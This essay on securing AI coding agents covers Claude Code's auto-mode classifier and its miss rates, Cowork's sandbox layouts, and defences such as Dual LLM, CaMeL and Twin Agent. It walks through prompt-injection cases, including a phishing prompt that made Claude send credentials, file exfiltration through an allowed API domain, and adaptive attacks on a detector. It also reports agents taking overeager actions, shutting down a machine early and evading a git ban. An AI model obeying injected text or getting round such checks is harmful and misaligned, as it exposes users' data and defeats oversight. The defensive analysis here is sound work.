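The sandbox doesn't help with a command that needs the network or something else outside it. For such cases Anthropic added *auto mode* in March 2026, in which a second model decides whether an action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

1. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier.
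2. For most other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check objects, the classifier reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. Claude therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly.

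Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Measure | Quick check alone | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An *overeager* action goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help, for example by using a credential the agent happened to find. A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

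In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can erase other people's work from a branch. The classifier has to infer how much authority the user meant to give, which ordinary requests often leave unclear.

Blocking 0.4% of harmless actions causes little disruption, because Claude receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

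In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. In the study with paid testers, the classifier had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These results don't replace the 17% figure, because a clearly dangerous command is presumably easier to recognise than a helpful action that goes slightly too far.

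Another test is only weak evidence that the classifier stops prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop.

In its May account, Anthropic called the classifier one layer of defence inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". But according to its current documentation, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode, while the sandbox stays off until somebody enables it. By default, users therefore have a classifier but no operating-system boundary. The classifier is probably better than prompts that people barely read, but any command it wrongly approves runs with all the user's rights. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

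### Moving Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine

Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgment. The first version of Cowork, including its agent loop, ran in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine could access the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder, while credentials stayed in the host computer's keychain.

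In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox can let a command run unsandboxed, and injected text or a tired user can get it to do so. Cowork's first version was more secure in this respect because no outside process had the authority to make such an exception.

However, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable, and Claude couldn't even help the user find the cause. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the virtual machine:

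```
              USER'S COMPUTER        VIRTUAL MACHINE
before:       desktop app            agent loop, model's code
after:        desktop app,           model's code
              agent loop
```

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork can now keep using its file and web tools if the virtual machine fails. Until the machine recovers, shell commands report that the workspace is unavailable.

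Microsoft had chosen much the same layout to protect its policy checks from the model's code. Cowork gets the same protection because code in the virtual machine no longer runs alongside the agent loop.

Anthropic says the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the code can reach. That is true of shell commands, but the loop's own file operations and web fetches now run on the user's computer, where only Cowork's permission checks restrict them. A mistake in those checks could expose files that the virtual machine would have hidden.

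Anthropic uses symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another location, to show how easily such a check can go wrong. If Cowork checks a path before following its links, a link inside the permitted folder can lead to a file outside it. Cowork has to follow the links first and then check the resulting path.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some couldn't run inside it at all because they had to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as databases. Cowork now treats these servers like any other software a user installs, so the virtual machine gives no protection from a malicious server, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

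By October 2026 Anthropic had changed the arrangement again. New Cowork sessions run in the cloud by default, with the agent loop and the model's code together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Local sessions remain for existing desktop installations. Each placement protects different things:

| Placement | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loop and code in a local virtual machine | The rest of the computer, from both | A failed virtual machine stops the whole product |
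| Loop on the computer, code in the virtual machine | The computer and the loop, from the model's code | The loop's file and web tools depend on Cowork's own checks |
| Loop and code in a cloud sandbox | The computer and the company's network, from both | The user's files go to Anthropic's servers for processing |

The cloud version again runs the loop in the same sandbox as the model's code, but keeps important controls outside it. A proxy there limits network traffic, and the tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox. Startup failures should also matter less, since Anthropic can presumably replace a sandbox on its own servers more easily than it can repair a virtual machine on a customer's laptop.

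A cloud session can still request files from the user's computer. The desktop app handles these requests and limits them to folders the user has connected. If the app is offline, the session can't reach the computer.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a service for companies that want to keep tools and files on their own systems. The agent loop stays on Anthropic's servers, and the tools run on the customer's infrastructure. The model still receives whatever the tools return.

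### Settings loaded before the user trusted them

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, but three of the vulnerabilities arose because it read the project's settings before users answered. Some settings can run commands, so a stranger's repository could run a command on the developer's computer without consent.

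Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or acting on a project's settings. Anthropic now advises developers to treat a newly opened project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the computer. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a guard must check every access, including those during startup.

### A phishing exercise that worked 24 times out of 25

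In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could reach Claude Code through its user. The researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The prompt's routine steps concealed an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

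The result exposes a weakness in defences that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes. The instruction came from the user, so Claude had no sign that anything was wrong. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. The runs all repeated a single prompt, so they don't show how often phishing would work in general.

A network rule would have blocked the upload regardless of what the user seemed to want, and a file rule could have blocked access to the credentials. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default, but users have to set up the file rule themselves.

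Auto mode now has a rule against sending secrets outside, even when the user asks it to. The rule addresses this kind of attack, but it depends on the classifier recognising the secret and the destination. Anthropic doesn't report repeating the exercise with auto mode on.

The exercise nearly caused a second problem when the team shared the prompt on Slack, which some of the company's own agents read. Somebody pointed this out, and the team added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

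### Why an allowed domain grants every function behind it

Cowork limits network traffic to a list of allowed domains. The list has to include `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork needs Anthropic's API. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could get files out through that address, as Willison (2026) reported.

The attack relied on a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. Hidden instructions in the file got Claude to upload the user's other files to Anthropic's file storage service with the attacker's key. Cowork's proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its allowlist, and the files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

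Anthropic now recommends thinking of each entry on the list as a grant of capability, whereas it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. A domain often offers many functions, and an agent that can reach the domain can try to use any of them. In this case, permission to contact the model was also permission to upload files to any Anthropic account. Similarly, a harness that allows GitHub's entire domain so that an agent can download a package may also let the agent publish a file.

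Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second check. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session:

| Request to Anthropic's API | Old check: is the domain allowed? | New check: is it the session's token? |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork contacts the model with the session's token | Passes | Passes |
| Injected instructions upload a file with the attacker's key | Passes | Fails |

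The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from somewhere else. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs. But code that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

Tying requests to one account works well for Anthropic's API because Cowork needs only one account there. It is harder for a service where the agent has good reasons to reach many accounts. Claude Code's ordinary proxy doesn't do this. By default it checks only the domain name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so the agent can still reach everything behind an allowed domain.

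Anthropic built a narrower check for Git in the cloud version of Claude Code. A proxy outside the sandbox acts as a credential broker for GitHub. When Anthropic launched the service in October 2025, the proxy also checked that each push went to the configured branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the proxy rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, and GitHub's rules determine which branches a session may change. A team that hasn't set up those rules may be giving the agent more access than it expects.

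### Monitoring tools that can't see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When Cowork runs locally, the agent runs in a virtual machine that isolates it from the rest of the computer. The endpoint software can detect the virtual machine but can't inspect the programs inside it, so the company's security staff can't watch what the agent does.

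Administrators can export event logs from Cowork, but Anthropic acknowledges that reading logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. Moving sessions to the cloud doesn't help, because they then run entirely outside the company's computers. For a company that has to monitor all its endpoints, this may be reason enough not to use Cowork.

Logs also have limited value after a prompt injection. If injected text gets an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log shows an ordinary, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect a tool's output before the model reads it, even though this adds delay and doesn't catch every injection.

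### Standard isolation and custom parts

Anthropic concludes that the standard isolation tools held in all its products, while the parts it had built around them failed. The standard tools include hypervisors, which run virtual machines; seccomp, which limits the system calls a Linux program can make; and gVisor, which isolates the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. Attackers and researchers have been testing these tools for years, so they probably have fewer undiscovered faults than a new proxy.

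But the age of the code doesn't explain every failure. A well-tested proxy with the same list of domains would also have let the stolen files through, because the fault was in the rule. In the phishing exercise, Claude had access to the credentials and the network and used both as instructed, so no component was broken.

A developer who builds on standard isolation still has to install its security updates and check how much of the host the sandbox can reach. In July 2026, after the May account, researchers combined a Linux kernel flaw with the way Cowork shared files to get from its local virtual machine to files across a Mac, according to *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* (The Next Web).

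## Dual LLM, CaMeL and Twin Agent: separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Microsoft's microVM and Anthropic's virtual machine confine the code that a model writes but not its choice of actions, because the model still reads tool output and picks the next action from the same prompt. For example, an email could contain text that gets an assistant to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The assistant would call its ordinary email tool, a credential broker would add the right token, and the attacker would receive the mail without breaching any boundary between processes.

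OpenSSH's privilege separation works because the process that parses a stranger's packets doesn't decide whether the login succeeded. To copy this design, an agent needs one model to read hostile text and another to choose privileged actions. Both can be copies of the same model, as long as each has its own conversation.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this split for assistants with access to private data. A *privileged* model takes the user's requests and can call tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may control it at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

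1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it reaches only a model that has no tools. Willison allows one exception to the rule that the quarantined model's output never reaches the privileged model. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

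Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also target the user, for example with a summary that persuades them to paste private data into a website.

### A correct plan with the wrong address

The pattern has another weakness, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document. Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and the name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and if an attacker has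 tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

Hardy's compiler made the same mistake when it wrote to whatever file a user named. The Dual LLM pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) models the pattern mathematically and assumes the worst case for those values, in which the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answer and that answer may depend on any secret in the question.

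### One email task in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") to close this gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, based on Willison's example, CaMeL turns the request into a short program:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
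send_email(to=address, body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

**Planning.** The privileged model writes this program in a restricted version of Python. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but not the email, so nothing in the email can add a line to the program.

**Tracking.** An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter tags `email` as coming from an outside source. When the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from it, `address` inherits that tag.

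**Checking.** Before the interpreter calls `send_email`, it runs a *policy*, a small function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". Here the policy allows the call only if the recipient is trusted. If the user's settings list the address as a known contact, CaMeL sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user whether to send it.

Suppose hidden text in the email gets the quarantined model to return an attacker's address. The program can still only send one reminder, and the interpreter asks before sending it because the address came from an untrusted email and isn't a known contact. A policy can also check who may read the contents, and block a confidential document from going to a known contact who isn't allowed to read it.

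The interpreter is the monitor in this design. CaMeL calls its tags "capabilities", but they are labels on data, whereas the capabilities Hardy wanted were tickets that grant access. The policy check is ordinary code, so an attacker can't sway it with persuasive wording as they might a classifier. Willison values this highly. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as security because attackers will look for the other 1%.

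The split also helps with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer could do it, and the company that runs the privileged model would never see the email.

But someone has to write the policies and keep them current, and a strict policy brings back the permission prompts that people stop reading. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, still finds such policies hard to think through.

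### Attacks that fit inside the plan

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measures how much of the protection comes from the plan and how much from the policies. It uses the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. In 97 of 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that the user's task would never include, such as a payment during a request to summarise transactions. A plan made in advance normally stops these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the plan already contains an action that the attacker could use.

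They then ran CaMeL on two models with the policies off and on:

| Measure | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 66.7% and 70.8% | 37.5% and 37.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded, both models | 5 of 622 | 0 of 588 |

The completion rates are rough because they come from only 16 different tasks. As measured, the policies lowered the completion rate by about 30 percentage points and stopped five attacks. These results probably understate the policies' value, because the benchmark's attacks mostly try to add actions, while an attacker who knew how CaMeL works would try to change a payment's recipient instead.

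Two of the five successes came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction it found, with a branch for each tool. The plan was fixed but so general that the file's author had as much control as they would have over an agent with no split.

Garby and colleagues also found faults in the interpreter. CaMeL tags a variable only when an assignment to it runs. Suppose a program sets `rich = True`, then changes it to `False` if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the second assignment doesn't run, so `rich` has no secret tag even though its value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL could also treat an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text. Both faults look fixable, but they show how much code has to be correct before the tags are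 reliable.

Garby and colleagues' own agent has machine-checked proofs that its interpreter tracks values correctly. Its plans can *endorse* a particular untrusted value in advance, which permits the agent to act on it. The agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. Both targeted a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate payment fail. When the user wants the agent to do what a document says, knowing where the document came from isn't enough to decide whether the agent should follow it.

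### The cost of planning before reading

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks on all of AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. To save computing time, they let CaMeL try a plan three times instead of the default ten. They put the original result at about 35%, so the change explains only about four points of the gap. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate run in which CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and none of 629 attacks succeeded. Both sources present rival defences, but their completion rates for CaMeL are similar.

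On the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL also needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an agent with no defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

CaMeL loses some tasks because of its policies and others because it has to plan before seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with the policies turned off, on industrial maintenance tasks that involved several agents. CaMeL still lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In most of the failures, the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. An ordinary agent can choose another tool after reading a result, whereas CaMeL can only follow branches that the privileged model wrote in advance. The researchers also had to add the exact output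 format to every tool's description, because the privileged model writes the program that parses the output without ever seeing that output.

Stronger models anticipate more, so the drawback should keep shrinking. The limit is clearest where each step depends on the last. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that went unused in a given run. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary ones. Attackers could still lead an agent down a harmful branch already in the plan, for instance by getting it to click a disguised advertisement that opened a malicious site. Policies are hard to write for these agents because the effect of a click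 depends on what is on the screen.

One advantage of a fixed plan is that software can inspect it before anything happens. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks rules about the order of actions, such as "nobody disconnects a machine from the network without approval from the incident response team". If a plan could break a rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model how and prompts it to fix the plan. Azure SRE Agent shut down a virtual machine before all the safety checks were complete, and a rule like this could have caught a plan to do that.

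### When one agent instructs another

Coding agents often delegate work to other agents, and CaMeL's protection can be lost when they do. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, and a coordinating agent summarised them and put the summary into its request to a notification agent.

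The notification agent treated that request as a trusted instruction from its user. Some hostile text from the records survived in the summary, and the notification agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Each agent had followed a plan based only on input it treated as trusted.

The researchers fixed this by giving each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't read the data channel. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no defence to 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and to zero with the two channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so stronger attacks would be a better test.

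### Passing only numbers and fixed choices

Neither Dual LLM nor CaMeL suits an agent that fixes bugs. Such an agent has to choose which files to open based on the contents of a bug report, and anyone can write a bug report on a public repository.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model send the privileged one only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold a sentence, so they can't carry an instruction. This extends Willison's exception for fixed categories. RLBox's tainted types in Firefox also restrict what crosses a boundary, but RLBox requires a programmer to write a check for each value.

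For bug fixing, the quarantined model reads the report, explores a copy of the repository and returns a form with the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the file numbers and line ranges that look suspicious. A planning agent that sees only the form and a clean copy of the repository writes three possible plans. A judge that has read the report then picks one, but can return only its number. The privileged agent carries out the chosen plan on a clean copy.

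With GPT-5.2, attack success fell from 98.9% to zero, and the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. An online shopping agent and a calendar agent lost no measurable performance, because two scores for each product review, or a list of meeting times, contained most of the information they needed. Replacing a bug report with a form removes much more of the information an agent needs.

The bug form took considerable trial and error to design, so a new kind of task may need similar work. An attacker can also put false information in a permitted form, for example by pointing the agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues classify this as deception rather than prompt injection and leave it out of their tests.

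### Twin Agent's short hints

Twin Agent, which Hu and colleagues published in July 2026, allows ordinary language across the boundary but limits its length. An exploring agent (they call it the "Explore Agent") reads the untrusted text and can't perform privileged actions. An acting agent (the "Safe Agent") can perform them but can't read that text. For bug fixing, the arrangement looks like this:

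```
issue text --> EXPLORING AGENT --hint--> detector --> ACTING AGENT
                     ^                                     |
                     |                              runs a command
                     |                                     |
                     +------- command and its output ------+
```

At each step, the exploring agent sees everything the acting agent has done so far. It works out what it would do next and whether the acting agent could reach the same decision without the issue text. If not, it sends the missing fact in a hint of up to 100 characters, and otherwise it sends nothing. The idea comes from compression methods that store only the difference from what the receiver already has.

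A second model checks each hint for signs of prompt injection and blocks any hint that looks suspicious. The acting agent also has instructions to treat hints as background information, never as commands.

Hu and colleagues found that successful attacks on the strongest current models tend to be long, while a useful fact about a bug can be short. The design depends on this difference, which means a tight length limit should block more attacks than useful facts.

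They tested it on 232 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, after adding hostile instructions to the issue text. An attack counted as successful if the final patch contained the attacker's change. Their results and those for typed channels fit on one scale, from no information to the whole issue:

| What the acting agent gets from the issue | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded | Tested by |
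|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | Hu and colleagues |
| Numbers and fixed choices | 45.0% | 0% | Jacob and colleagues |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% | Hu and colleagues |
| The whole text | 61.2% | 97.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| The whole text | 68.3% | 98.9% | Jacob and colleagues |

Both teams used GPT-5.2, but on different selections of tasks, so the comparison is approximate. Agents using typed channels fixed about two thirds as many bugs as the undefended agent, and those using hints fixed at least as many. Twin Agent fixed three more bugs than the undefended agent, a lead of 1.3 points that could easily be chance.

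Hu and colleagues compare Twin Agent on these tasks only with the two extremes. An agent that learns nothing about a bug will fail to fix it, and Dongol makes the related point that a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure. Typed channels would be a more demanding comparison, but Hu and colleagues only discuss them and don't test them in the experiment, although the two papers share three authors.

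### An attacker who knows about the hints

The zero in the table is for attacks written without Twin Agent in mind. Hu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They used an automated search that accounted for the detector to produce 20 short hostile hints, and put hostile text in the issue to make the exploring agent pass them on. The agent did so every time, so this attack gives the attacker complete control of it, as a good test of privilege separation should.

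The attacker's change got into the repository in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7%. The detector let at least one hostile hint through in 57 tasks, but in most of those the acting agent looked into the hint and then fixed the real bug. When the researchers reran the 11 tasks where the attack had succeeded, five times each, it failed in all 55 runs. They conclude that the attack had succeeded by chance.

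A 4.7% success rate offers little protection if the attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, about 15 hostile issues give a better than even chance of at least one success, and opening issues takes almost no effort. The search optimised hints against only a single step of the acting agent's work, because searching over whole tasks would have cost too much. A better-funded attacker might do better than 4.7%.

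The length limit applies to each hint, and the exploring agent can send one at every step, so a long session could carry far more than 100 characters of hostile text. Hu and colleagues tried limits from 50 to 200 characters and found that more information raised both the share of bugs fixed and the risk, but they measured the share of bugs fixed on only 20 bugs. A harness developer would need to know how the risk grows with the total length of all the hints in a session.

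Twin Agent has no formal guarantee, as its designers acknowledge. If CaMeL's interpreter is sound, hostile text cannot add actions to the plan, however persuasive it is. Twin Agent instead relies on two models, the detector and the acting agent, to resist short hostile messages. A better model may resist more of them, but resisting 95% would still fail Willison's standard.

### What else the Twin Agent figures leave open

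On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks with hints of up to 200 characters, slightly more than the undefended agent, and attack success fell from 41.5% to 0.1%. The average hides a large loss in one group of tasks:

| AgentDojo tasks | Completed, undefended | Completed, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 66.7% |
| Travel | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 56.2% |

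On Slack, Twin Agent completed 14 of 21 tasks instead of 19. Hu and colleagues don't explain the loss. The tasks include reading web pages and posting messages, so the acting agent may have needed more text than fits in a hint. Slack is also where the undefended agent was most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 92.4% of the time. The researchers ran no adaptive attack on AgentDojo.

In another set of 60 business and finance tasks, two of the standard attacks still succeeded against each model tested. GPT-5.2 completed 95% of the tasks with or without Twin Agent.

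For a coding agent, the most important gap is that the experiment treated the repository's code, comments and documentation as safe. The acting agent couldn't read the issue, but it could read every file in the repository and the output of every command it ran. On a real project, outsiders contribute code, comments and documentation, and installed packages add more text that nobody on the team wrote. A maintainer who used Twin Agent to review a stranger's pull request would show the stranger's text directly to the agent with write access.

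The exploring agent could also filter command output, as it does tool results on AgentDojo. The acting agent would then have to repair code it knew only from short hints. Hu and colleagues didn't test how many bugs it could fix that way.

The tests also counted only crude damage, such as a deleted file or a stray line of text. An attacker might instead file an issue describing a security check as a bug and ask for its removal. That request could fit in a short, factual-sounding hint, and the resulting patch would look like ordinary work. Because the agent's purpose is to change code in response to strangers' reports, somebody still has to review the patch.

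Twin Agent costs about twice as much per task as the undefended agent, because two agents work through every step. That may be acceptable for an agent that handles issues from the public, but it may be hard to justify when only team members can write issues.

### Removing tools once the agent has read something hostile

Some tasks don't need a second agent. A harness can let a single agent use all its tools until it first reads untrusted text, and then remove the ones an attacker could use. For example, an agent that looks up an account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary doesn't need to fetch a web page after reading the email, so the harness can remove that tool without affecting the task.

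Dongol proved that this prevents leaks if the harness removes every tool that an injected instruction could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them. The proof shows that the agent leaks no more than an imaginary one that has the same plan but never obeys injected text. It assumes that each injected instruction makes a single call. It also requires a plan fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary coding agent that chooses each command as it goes. It doesn't cover damage other than leaks.

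The timing matters because an injected call can come at any moment after the agent reads the text. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, so an injected call can send the secret out before that happens.

A task that has to send a reply after reading an email can't use this method, so the user might approve the reply instead. Dongol shows that the approval has to cover the exact message. If it only permits the next use of the email tool, an injected call can use up the approval first by sending private data, and the harness then refuses the reply the user wanted. With an exact approval, only the message the user has seen can go out.

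## Designing a coding agent's harness: credentials, network access and write access

An agent that fixes publicly reported bugs needs nearly every protection described so far. Suppose a stranger reports that an open-source calendar program crashes on 29 February. The agent must read the report, install the project's packages, edit the code, run the tests and open a pull request. Outsiders wrote the report and the packages, yet the job also needs credentials, internet access and a way to change the repository.

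If a harness does all its work in one process under a developer's account, an attacker who steers the agent can use all the developer's rights. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes such a harness as Hardy's confused deputy. It takes instructions from both the person who installed the agent and whatever file or tool description the agent retrieved last.

### Six components and their rights

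A safer harness divides the job like this:

```
bug report --> READER --form--> PLANNER <--commands, results--> WORKER
WORKER --downloads--> EGRESS PROXY --> package registry
WORKER --commit--> CHANGE GATE --> CREDENTIAL BROKER --> GitHub
```

| Component | May read | May write | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader (a model) | The bug report | A short form | Nothing |
| Planner (a model) | The form, the code, command output | Commands and edits for the worker | Nothing |
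| Sandboxed worker | Its own copy of the code, the packages | That copy | At most a handle for private packages |
| Credential broker | Requests that need a credential | The same requests, with the credential added | The right to issue short-lived tokens |
| Egress proxy | Where each connection is going | A log | The list of permitted addresses |
| Change gate | The finished commit, the test results | One branch, one pull request | The rules for acceptable changes |

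The harness's own code runs outside the worker's sandbox, passes messages between the components and enforces these limits. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) place the trust boundary in much the same position. They treat the model, any instructions injected into it and the code it writes as untrusted, and run the safeguards outside the agent's container, which they assume the agent cannot escape.

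Agents may get around a list of forbidden commands, although such a list would be simpler. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that evaded a ban on `git` by calling Git's functions from a Python script.

### Fixing the calendar bug

1. The reader, which has no tools, fills in a form. The bug is a "crash", the date is 2028-02-29, and the suspicious file is number 14 on a list.
2. The planner sees the form and a clean copy of the code, and decides to reproduce the crash.
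3. A fresh sandbox that doesn't contain the code downloads the packages named in the project's lockfile, a list of exact versions. The egress proxy allows connections only to the package registry.
4. The harness cuts off the network, adds a copy of the code and installs the packages. The planner then sends edits and test commands to the worker and reads the results until the tests pass.
5. The harness saves the result as a commit and runs the tests again in a new sandbox.
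6. The change gate checks which files the commit changes. It then pushes the commit to one new branch through the broker and opens a pull request.
7. A maintainer reviews that commit and decides whether to merge it.

Running the tests a second time in a new sandbox prevents the worker from passing them by tampering with its own sandbox. It doesn't help against a hostile package in the lockfile, because the new sandbox installs the same package.

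The form could be narrower still. L3M, an agent harness from Amazon, can start a reader with no rights, ask it one question about a web page, and convert its reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) calculate in *L3M* that each reply gives the page at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence over the agent that acts. An agent can sort bug reports with such replies, but it can't fix the bugs. If the form leaves out too much, short hints like Twin Agent's are an alternative, though their guarantee is weaker.

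The planner also reads old code comments and test output, and either can contain injected text. The reader removes an attacker's easiest route to the planner, but the planner still can't be trusted. The other components therefore have to limit the damage when the planner follows injected instructions.

### If an attacker takes over one component

| Component | What the attacker gains | What stays protected |
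|---|---|---|
| Reader | False answers on the form, such as the wrong file | The attacker can't run commands or send the planner a written instruction |
| Planner | A free choice of edits and permitted commands | Credentials, other repositories, the main branch |
| Worker | Its copy of the code, and control of the commit and the first test results | The developer's files, credentials, the main branch |
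| Credential broker | Every credential it can issue | Anything GitHub doesn't let those credentials do |
| Egress proxy | Connections from the sandbox to any address | Credentials, the repository |
| Change gate | Any commit on the agent's branch | The main branch, if merging needs a maintainer |

An attacker who controls the reader, planner or worker can do the most lasting harm through a bad pull request, so the maintainer's review matters in all three cases. For a private project, the attacker might also steal the source code, because the worker can read it and could send it out through any permitted address.

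The broker is the most valuable target for an attacker. Its GitHub account shouldn't have administrator rights, because an administrator can remove the rules that protect the main branch. Azure SRE Agent combines the broker with the egress proxy, which lets one component check a request's destination before adding a credential. But an attacker who took over that component would gain both the credentials and unrestricted network access.

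An attacker who controlled the harness's code could ignore every limit the harness enforces. GitHub's limits on the agent's account would still hold, so they are worth setting up even when the harness is carefully designed.

### Credentials: a broker protects the key but not its use

OpenSSH's signature request is a good model for handling credentials, because it lets the calendar agent get its commit onto GitHub without seeing a token. If the worker needs private packages, it can use a handle like those in Azure SRE Agent.

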